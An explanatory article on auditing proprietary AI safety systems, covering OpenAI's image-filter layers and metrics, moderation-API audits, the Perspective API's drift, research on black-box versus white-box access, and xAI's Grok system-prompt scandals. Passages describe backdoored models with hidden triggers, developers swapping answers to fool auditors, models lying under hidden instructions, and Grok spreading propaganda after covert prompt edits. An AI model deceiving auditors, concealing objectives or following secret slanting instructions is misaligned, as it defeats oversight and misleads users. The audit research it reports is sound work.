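# Auditing proprietary AI safety systems: publishing prompts, classifiers and evaluation code

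## What a commercial safety system contains and what it takes to check a claim about it

An AI safety system is everything in and around a deployed model that is used to prevent harmful behaviour. It includes the refusals developers train into the model, the standing instructions they give it, the filters they apply to its inputs and outputs, and their monitoring of customers' accounts. Companies that sell AI publish claims about how well these systems work, often as percentages in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. They seldom publish all the instructions, filters and test software behind those percentages. In an audit, someone independent of the developer tests such a claim. How much the auditor can check depends largely on which of the unpublished parts they can see.

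In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, an early and detailed call for checkable claims, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that ethics principles are not binding and that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows its own. They asked developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess using evidence and arguments. They also proposed ways to supply that evidence through institutions (outside audits, for example), software and hardware.

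### One request, from prompt to picture

OpenAI's image generator is a convenient example because OpenAI has described most of its layers individually. Suppose a user asks the generator for a realistic photograph of a real politician taking a bribe.

In a typical chat product, the developer's software first puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions about how the model should behave, in front of the user's words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) includes no system prompt and starts with the next stage, the input classifier. A safety classifier is a model that labels content as allowed or disallowed. In OpenAI's system, a language model using special-purpose safety prompts checks the request against OpenAI's policies, and the system refuses if it finds a violation. A request that passes goes to a separate "safety reasoning model", which examines the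 text and any uploaded pictures and can stop the process before the image model draws anything.

Trained refusals are part of the generating model. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, explains that the company trained the slower "thinking" mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. On prompts written to provoke violations, 22.0% of the pictures from the ordinary mode broke OpenAI's policy before any filtering, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode.

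The safety reasoning model then serves as an output classifier, blocking the finished picture if it breaks the rules. Account-level monitoring follows and covers multiple conversations. For biological misuse, OpenAI combines reasoning models with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts that show a continuing pattern of abuse.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks content or sends it for review. OpenAI gives no thresholds for the image generator in either card, but its free public filter, a different product, illustrates how scores relate to decisions. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide for developers, uses a frame from a war film as its example. The filter scores the frame 0.86 out of 1 for violence and flags it, but scores it 0.38 for graphic violence and doesn't flag it in that category. A developer who raised the threshold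 for graphic violence from 0.3 to 0.5 would let the frame through instead of blocking it, without changing the classifier.

A customer sees little of this. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide says that when the programming interface (API) blocks a picture, the error message may include the stage and a coarse category "without exposing internal classifier labels or scores".

| Part | Role in the image generator | What an outsider sees |
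|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the conversation | Nothing in the system card |
| Input classifier | Checks on the request and on uploaded pictures | An error, sometimes with the label "input" and a category such as "violence" |
| Trained refusals | A harmless picture in place of a harmful one | The picture, with no record of what the model avoided |
| Output classifier | Check on the finished picture | An error, sometimes with the label "output", and no picture |
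| Threshold | The cut-off for blocking, where a filter uses scores | A choice between "auto" and "low" strictness, but no numbers |
| Account monitoring | Search for repeated misuse | A suspension, if one comes |

### Recall, precision and false positives

Recall is the share of harmful items that a classifier catches. In OpenAI's April test, the ordinary mode of Images 2.0 produced 685 pictures that broke policy, and the filters caught 658 of them, a recall of 96.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. If a filter flags 100 pictures and 80 of them break the policy, its precision is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter flags. A filter that stops 100 out of 10,000 innocent requests for birthday cards has a false positive rate of 1%.

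When harmful requests are rare, a filter can have high recall and a low false positive rate but still have low precision. For example, if 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a filter with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision is 950 / (950 + 9,990), or about 9%, so more than nine in ten of the blocked requests are harmless.

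Making a system more cautious can lead it to refuse more acceptable requests, even when its filters stay the same. When OpenAI tested its original GPT-4o image generator on prompts from outside testers, adding the chat model's own refusals to the filters raised the score for avoiding unsafe output from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the score for not refusing acceptable requests from 94.1% to 85.6%.

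Every such figure depends on a grader, the person, rule or model that decides whether each answer passes or fails, and on evaluation code, the software that sends the test prompts, collects the answers and computes the score. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used an automated grader and took the consensus of ten judgements on each picture. The evaluation code ran the prompts, passed 3,112 pictures to the grader and divided 658 by 685, the number of pictures the grader judged harmful. A harmful picture that both the filter and the grader judge harmless is left out of this calculation, so a grader that misses the same kinds of harmful picture as the filter will make recall look better than it is.

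### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the usual terms for access from security and software testing. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer who types a request and gets back a picture or an error. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity, and so could trace which internal signals precede a refusal. Grey-box access is between the two. An auditor might see the probability that a language model gives to each possible next word, but not the model's weights. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as its source code or internal test reports.

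These terms fit a single model better than a stack of filters. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access cannot study the input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms to the filters. An auditor who can only switch the classifiers on and off has black-box access, one who can see their response to each prompt has grey-box access, and one who can inspect and test them in isolation has white-box access. The paper grades documentation on a separate scale, where a bare list of safeguards counts as minimal disclosure and the filters' thresholds and accuracy figures count as "substantial" disclosure.

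### "Our system blocks 95% of harmful requests"

A claim that a safety system blocks a certain percentage of harmful requests can be read in several ways, and one table row in OpenAI's September results supports three different figures. OpenAI ran prompts designed to provoke violations through a model called GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. Of these, 77.0% led to a safe picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended with the user seeing an unsafe picture. In the literal sense, the system blocked about 22% of harmful requests. If every blocked prompt would have produced an unsafe picture, as OpenAI's column label implies, the system stopped 21.9 of every 22.99 unsafe pictures, or 95%. If every outcome other than an unsafe picture counts as a success, the figure is 99%.

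An outsider testing the claim therefore needs to know what the company counted and which requests it tried. OpenAI wrote its prompts to be difficult and warns that the results do not show how often such prompts arise in ordinary use. The same division gives 99% for sexual content and 78% for the category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, so a company could raise its average by adding sexual prompts to the test without changing the system. Results for small categories are even less reliable. OpenAI reports that no unsafe extremist pictures got through, but it does not publish the number of prompts per category, and the percentages in that row fit a set of as few as 39. With 39 prompts and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

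A company's reported percentage can also rise or fall because its definition of harm changed, even if its filters stayed the same. OpenAI reported in April that it had shifted from matching content against a taxonomy to judging the real risk of a harmful output. An outsider checking the figure also needs to know whether the company's own model, paid reviewers or outside experts applied the definition. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors.

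Checking a claim also requires knowing which version of the system was tested and at what threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless content, so a recall figure means little without the setting that produced it. API customers can choose the less restrictive "low" setting for OpenAI's image generator, and neither card specifies which setting the tests used.

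The number of attempts matters because people try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and after 50 tries the chance would be 92%. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating one prompt may only produce the same refusal, while someone who rewords the request after each refusal may do better than this calculation suggests. Account suspension lowers the chance of success by ending the attempts, an effect that a success rate for single requests does not include.

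Finally, an auditor needs to know how many harmless requests the system blocked, because a system that refused everything would block 100% of harmful requests. OpenAI's tables for Images 2.0 and 2.5 cover only prompts meant to provoke violations, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from them. OpenAI says the biological filter's recall and precision are "comparable" to those of its text filters, but gives no figures for either in the cards.

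### Reproducible, valid, current

People who argue about such numbers often confuse three questions. Is the number reproducible, meaning that someone else who ran the same test would get the same result? Is it valid, meaning that it measures what it is claimed to measure? And is it current, meaning that it describes the system now running?

OpenAI has tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 at least twice, but it is already hard to judge whether the results are reproducible. In April, 27 of 3,112 pictures (0.9%) in the ordinary mode were unsafe and got past the filters. In September, OpenAI used the same product as a baseline for its successor, Sunburst, and put the share of unsafe pictures shown at 1.64%, nearly double. The prompts, grader or mode may have differed, or OpenAI may have changed the filters in between. The September card does not explain the difference, and an outsider cannot do so without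 the prompts and evaluation code. Chance may account for some of the gap. By OpenAI's own statistical test, the improvement from 1.64% to Sunburst's 1.09% was not significant.

A perfectly reproducible number can still be invalid evidence for a particular claim. In the April test, the filters had 96.1% recall in the ordinary mode and 87.5% in thinking mode, where they missed one violating picture in eight. Yet the share of safe results was nearly the same, at 99.1% and 99.2%, because thinking mode produced far fewer violating pictures. A company claiming that its filters catch nearly all violating pictures needs to cite recall, which was much lower in thinking mode. The share of safe results is the right measure if the claim is that hostile prompts seldom yield a harmful picture, at least for prompts like those in the test.

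Published figures can go out of date because of changes that a customer may never notice. OpenAI limits its September findings to a fixed set of test prompts and the configurations it evaluated, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. The safety layers change as well as the models. In April OpenAI described safety classifiers as making the first check on a request, and by September it was describing checks by a language model. Thresholds can also go out of date. OpenAI warns users of its public filter that it plans continuous upgrades and that rules based on particular scores may need recalibration. Test results can become outdated even when the filter stays the same. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), issued in June, gives accuracy figures from September 2024 and notes that they do not cover newer datasets.

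*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, so plain queries are useful here. But a tester can repeat a test only if the same system is still available. OpenAI offers some image models under dated names, such as gpt-image-2-2026-04-21, alongside the undated chatgpt-image-latest. A dated name identifies the image model but does not include a version number for the filters around it. OpenAI also shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, so its customers can no longer rerun a test on that model.

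## What can be learned by querying a closed system, and what deeper access adds

Most outsiders have only black-box access to a commercial safety system. They can still measure how often a filter makes mistakes and whose speech it misjudges, if the filter accepts many queries and they already know the right answers.

### Five million queries to five filters

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries between March and August 2024 to five commercial moderation APIs, run by OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. Websites use these services to score new comments for categories such as hate or threats. The auditors took texts from four public datasets that label each one as abusive or harmless, and counted how often the services' results differed from the labels.

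The table shows the results for two of the datasets. Civil Comments contains long reader comments in which the abuse is mostly explicit. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, contains implicit hate, such as a sentence that ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a group.

| Service | Abusive items missed, ToxiGen | Harmless items flagged, ToxiGen | Abusive items missed, Civil Comments | Harmless items flagged, Civil Comments |
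|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% | 39.1% | 1.8% | 58.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 63.9% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 33.2% (probably about 54%) | 5.6% | 25.6% | 17.1% |
| Perspective API | 75.4% | 1.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |

OpenAI's 33.2% miss rate is probably a mistake in the paper. ToxiGen has equal numbers of abusive and harmless items, so a filter with the two error rates listed for OpenAI would be right 80.6% of the time. The paper gives the filter's accuracy as 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of abusive items. The other four rows are consistent with their accuracy figures.

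Every filter missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the open abuse. Google's filter missed almost nothing in Civil Comments, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. It flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The highest false positive rate for any group was 99%.

Hartmann and colleagues also computed the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge the scores independently of any one threshold. The curve plots the share of abusive items caught against the share of harmless items wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen abusive item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

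Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful items in ToxiGen, yet its AUROC was 0.83. It usually scored hateful items above harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of them. Google's filter had an AUROC of 0.52 on HateXplain, a set of short posts. That is barely better than chance, so changing the threshold would have helped little. An auditor who saw only "blocked" or "allowed" at one setting could not have told whether a filter had a badly set threshold or scores that barely separated hateful items from harmless ones.

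The auditors could also check a published performance figure. Jigsaw's documentation gave Perspective an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on held-out test data. The audit found 0.97 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had released, and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figure was therefore reproducible on similar data, but it poorly predicted the filter's performance on other kinds of hate speech.

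The auditors changed one word at a time to find out what the filters were reacting to. In the paper's illustration, "Being Christian is fun" scores 0.36, compared with 0.40 for "Jewish" and 0.42 for "Muslim". The auditors built 25,738 such sentence pairs from templates and another 9,190 from real posts. Sentences with the word "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the majority term, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.3 to above 0.5. Words for Latino people, though, usually scored lower than "white". OpenAI's filter showed the least bias overall.

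The auditors then masked words in the sentences the filters had misclassified, to see which words had changed the score. In ToxiGen, "gay" and "muslim" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false alarms, while "lucky" and "health" contributed to its misses. This analysis alone took more than a million queries, and two weeks of continuous requests on the slower services.

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the datasets' labels, and a black-box audit that relies on faulty labels can miscount a filter's errors. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the apparent errors and judged that 13% of Perspective's false alarms were actually hateful. They also judged that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses, depending on the service, were harmless.

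Hartmann and colleagues could learn little about the filters they tested, and could not say which models their results described. Amazon and Microsoft gave neither a date nor a version for the models behind their filters. OpenAI gave a date but no version, and Google named its model, PaLM 2. Only Jigsaw discussed where its training data came from or offered real guidance on choosing a threshold. The auditors repeated their main tests in June and July 2024 and got consistent results, which suggests that the filters had not changed much since the spring.

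### When a test finds no failures

A company may support a safety claim with a test in which nothing went wrong. How much such a test can rule out depends on its size. Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of requests and a tester draws *n* requests at random. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, by the usual 95% standard, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

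(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which would let through 10,000 of every million such requests.

The rule is standard in medicine, where researchers face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment is harmless. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. In an AI evaluation, the grader looks for failures. If it detects only half of them, finding none in *n* samples is compatible with a failure rate as high as 6/*n*, rather than 3/*n*.

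Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a claim of less than one in a million takes about 3 million. At one query a second, the limit Perspective set, 3 million queries take 35 days. Splitting the sample into groups weakens the claim that can be made about each one. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, applies the same calculation to age and gender subgroups, and it also works for languages. If a tester spreads 300 prompts evenly over ten languages and sees no failures, each language has only 30 tests, and its failure rate could still be as high as 10%.

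The bound on the failure rate holds only for the population of requests that the tester sampled at random, and more queries do not correct for sampling the wrong requests. A red team's prompts are not a random sample of what users will send, and they are even less like the requests of an attacker, who looks for whatever the testers left out. Three hundred tests in English without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in Hindi, or for a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards) invented after the tests.

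### How Perspective API changed under its users

Jigsaw launched Perspective API in 2017 as a free service that scored text for toxicity, which it defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*. It also became a standard research tool. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to measure abuse in online debates, to remove toxic text from the training data of language models, and to grade what the models wrote.

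Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without giving users version numbers or a change log. It posted some updates to an announcement group, but told users it could not notify them of every change. Two researchers who scored the same text a year apart could get different results without knowing why.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed by rescoring old text. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored the prompts with Perspective before September 2020 and counted 21,744 as toxic, meaning they scored above 0.5. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023, they counted 11,676. The paper reports this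 as a 49% fall, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way.

The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had 37 language models write continuations to the same 1,000 prompts and used Perspective to score the continuations. It scored each model once, when the model joined the benchmark, so models that joined at different times could be scored by different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models' stored continuations. The share rated toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 of the 37 in the ranking. For OpenAI's text-curie-001, the share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model went from 35th place to 23rd.

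Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, so a research team that scored its own output and copied its rivals' results from older papers could give its own method an unearned advantage by accident. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of UDDIA, a technique for reducing toxicity, within months of its publication, its worst-case toxicity score dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large difference.

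One recommendation is that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed control set, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore every earlier model if the control scores change. An auditor can likewise run a fixed control set repeatedly through any closed filter that still accepts queries. This can reveal that the filter has changed, but not what the company changed or why.

Perspective's biases were similarly easy to measure and hard to explain. Jigsaw's early tests found that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The company published the result and later ran a public competition on the problem. Other researchers found that the service flagged African-American English too often and rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It gave one insult a score of 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. The cause could have been the people who labelled the training data, their instructions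 or the texts they saw, but Jigsaw did not document any of these well enough for outsiders to tell which.

The material Jigsaw did publish was useful. Under its public definition, a toxic comment had to be rude and also likely to drive people away. The partly public instructions for labellers required only one of the two. The model therefore learned from labels that did not match the definition its users relied on, a mismatch that an outsider would have had trouble discovering from scores alone. The documentation also had gaps. For example, it did not mention that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text.

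Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. The company says that demand for a standalone tool has fallen and that it will not help users migrate. After that date, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rescore a disputed text or test a new explanation for a bias found earlier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets for later study. They also asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and the instructions it gave to labellers. They caution that Perspective attracted so much criticism partly because Jigsaw had published more about it than competitors had about their own filters, which may be no better.

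### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than queries, and that many calls for audits, including some in proposed laws, don't specify what the auditor may see. They reason that testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they pick the ones that seem relevant and can miss failures with strange triggers. For example, somebody may have hidden a backdoor in the model during training, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears.

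An auditor with the weights can search for failures more efficiently by calculating the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would change the output, and using it to move the input step by step towards a failure. This works well for images, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. It is harder for text, where one word has to replace another, but researchers have found workarounds. Casper and colleagues note that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by running white-box searches on open models and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones.

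With access to the weights, an auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor using queries can prove that a failure exists by finding an example, but a long run of good answers only puts an upper bound on the failure rate, as in the rule of three. The paper uses the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to suit conservatives or liberals. If a classifier with full access to the model's internal activity could not detect which side the user had mentioned, that would be good evidence that the model does not adjust its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, since a weak one might miss information that the model does use.

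White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further. Developers often suppress a harmful ability without removing it, and fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can restore it. An auditor can therefore use fine-tuning to check whether dangerous knowledge is absent from the model or only suppressed. This matters most if outsiders might later fine-tune the model too, because the weights leak or the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

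Casper and colleagues also worry about developers who know how their models will be tested. Such a developer could correct the answers to the auditor's questions without fixing the underlying flaw, or pass a simple statistical test for discrimination with a model whose internal reasoning is still biased.

Some questions require records from outside the model. An auditor could not learn from Perspective's weights who labelled the training data or what instructions the labellers were given. "Outside-the-box" access would cover such information, and Casper and colleagues consider it as important as access to the weights. Auditors can use training data to check whether a model was trained on the test questions, and a company's internal test reports help them avoid repeating work.

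Companies worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, and some have disputed that deeper access is more informative. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output audits. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, but they acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, that people writing prompts by hand are among the most effective attackers, and that methods for interpreting a model's internal activity remain imperfect. They consider white-box and thorough outside-the-box access necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

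The 2024 review compares techniques that different researchers had used on different systems. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, made a more direct comparison by having teams with different access search a model for a hidden objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. The result favours deeper access, but because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, it does not show whether the training data alone would have been enough.

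### Trading access for data

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to perform three audit tasks for which the right answers were already known. They separately varied how much access a probe had to the target model, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, with size standing in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's output. The next level added the numerical scores behind the output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, the internal stages of processing between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

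The first task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and measured each probe's average error. Seeing more of the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs. The same reasoning applies to the error rates in *Lost in Moderation*, which describe what the filters do with a given set of texts. A larger sample or better labels would probably have improved those estimates more than access to the filters' weights.

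The second task tested whether probes could catch a dishonest answer, in a setup close to the cheating that Casper and colleagues worry about. The auditor sends a query, and the developer secretly returns the model's answer to a different input. The researchers made the swap hard to spot by choosing a similar input that led to the opposite answer with about the same confidence. When the probes saw only the yes-or-no prediction, their AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Because a "no" looks the same whichever input produced it, a probe would have had to learn the whole target model to notice the swap.

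On average, access to the numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. These gains brought the average to only about 0.69, so even a probe with access to every layer often failed to tell honest answers from swapped ones. The experiment gives good reason to distrust bare predictions from a company that might cheat. But because its targets were tiny classifiers with five input features, it does not show how well auditors would catch such cheating in a commercial language model.

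**Detecting lies.** For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and got the same statement right when not told to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

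The probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 labelled transcripts and no access to the model's hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. Thirty times as much data could therefore nearly make up for an auditor having no view of the model's internal activity. Combining 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a company that granted access to a single layer would have given the auditor almost all the benefit, at least for this task.

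These averages hide large differences between models. Using the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, whose deeper layers continued to help. A rule about how much access an auditor needs could therefore be adequate for one company's model and too weak for another's. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box lie detectors only slightly outperformed black-box ones.

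The experiments support part of the case for deeper access. Internal information helped greatly with dishonest answers and lies but very little with fairness gaps, and its value often declined quickly. The probes only read the models' internal activity, so the experiments did not test how much auditors would gain from using gradients to search for harmful inputs, fine-tuning the models or examining training data. Goyal and colleagues call their scores a lower bound because a better auditing method might achieve more with the same resources.

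A more serious weakness of the lie detectors was their poor performance on kinds of lie that were missing from their training examples. Their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies, even with full access and the maximum amount of data. In one of the new settings, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. On this second kind of lie, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

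Extra training data often made the problem worse. For probes with access to hidden layers, more transcripts lowered the AUROC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, and for some kinds, more access to the model also made detection worse. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned to recognise traces of an instruction to deceive, which would be missing when a model lies for some other reason. The results for Llama fit this explanation, because its detector lost the least accuracy in a game where the hidden instructions could also tell the model to lie.

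An auditor of a commercial model would face this difficulty from the start. The researchers had thousands of transcripts with reliable labels, but an auditor looking for an unknown form of deception has no labelled examples of it. For that auditor, 0.67 is a more realistic expectation than 0.99, even with access to every layer of the model.

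## Publishing the system prompt

Developers write system prompts in ordinary language, so an outsider can read one in a few minutes. A company can also publish its prompt without giving away its model. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues for publishing system prompts. The essay is about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The case for public prompts

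The argument for publishing system prompts starts with how much faster a company can edit a prompt than train a model. To train a model, the company writes a model spec, a document stating how it intends the model to behave. Researchers and AI models turn the spec into thousands of questions and answers, and the company trains the model on them, often for weeks or months. When the company edits the system prompt instead, users see only the resulting answers. The prompt is therefore the easiest place for anyone inside the company to tilt a chatbot's answers on a controversial question.

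If the prompt is public, people can notice such an edit and blame the company for it. A dishonest company could still publish one prompt and run another, but the AI Futures Project expects ordinary corporate law to discourage this. Food companies could lie about calories, and banks could lie about the safety of deposits, but most are honest about most things because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. The essay also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, so that employees can safely report secret instructions.

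A company could also train a bias into the model, which takes longer but keeps it out of the prompt. The essay therefore asks companies to publish their specs too, except for dangerous passages that they can justify redacting. It suggests that publication might deter, for example, chatbots that steer people towards their owner's opinions or recommend a particular antidepressant to sad users because the manufacturer paid. The forecasters' long-term worry is a spec that instructs a superintelligent system to obey the company's chief executive even when this breaks the system's own ethical rules.

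Grok is a good test of this reasoning because xAI has had several scandals over Grok's instructions, both before and after it began publishing them.

### February 2025: an instruction that users extracted

Less than a week after Grok 3's release, a user posted screenshots of its system prompt. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and made the change without asking. He said xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

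*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, dates Babuschkin's posts about the change to 23 February 2025 in its source list. Some accounts wrongly place the episode in 2024, before Grok 3 existed. The AI Futures Project, writing in 2025, places it "last year", and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gives February 2024.

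The episode supports the first two steps of the argument. One employee had changed Grok's account of its owner with a single sentence, and xAI withdrew the sentence once people could read it. xAI had not yet published its prompts, but it let Grok repeat them. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin wrote that the company left the prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

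Extracting a prompt from a chatbot is less reliable than reading a published copy, because the model may garble the text or make it up. In February Babuschkin's admission settled whether the extracted text was genuine, but a later case remained unresolved. In July 2025 a customer reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not reveal its prompt. The software developer Simon Willison discussed the report in a blog post, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, and then added two corrections. The refusal might have been a display fault, and a prompt that another user had extracted might have been ordinary Grok 4's prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web. Willison concluded that nobody outside the company could tell.

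### May 2025: a change that bypassed review

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people on X who had asked about baseball, animals or taxes. In a statement reprinted in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The company promised extra checks on prompt changes and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub and said the public would be able to review every change.

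Users could tell something was wrong without seeing the system prompt, because Grok's answers had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction that affected only relevant conversations, such as one to slightly slant answers about South African politics, would have been harder to notice. A published prompt would be most useful for catching that kind of change.

It is less clear that publication would have exposed this edit. VentureBeat noted that xAI had not specified exactly what changed. The AI Futures Project quotes wording that came from Grok itself and warns that Grok may have invented it. It also mentions a suggestion that the instruction reached Grok through a connected tool rather than the prompt, in which case a public prompt would have shown nothing unusual. Even if the edit was in the prompt, whoever made it had avoided the company's internal review. If staff copy prompts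 to a public page by hand, someone who evades review can also leave that page unchanged.

### July 2025: one prompt on GitHub, another in use

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's public instructions. As Czopek recounts, they directed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge reported the change on 7 July. The next day, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the directive that day, according to an NPR story published by Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

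At first, publication worked roughly as the AI Futures Project had hoped. Journalists found a questionable instruction and reported it a day before the posts about Hitler. But they could not make xAI withdraw it, and xAI kept it until the harm was public.

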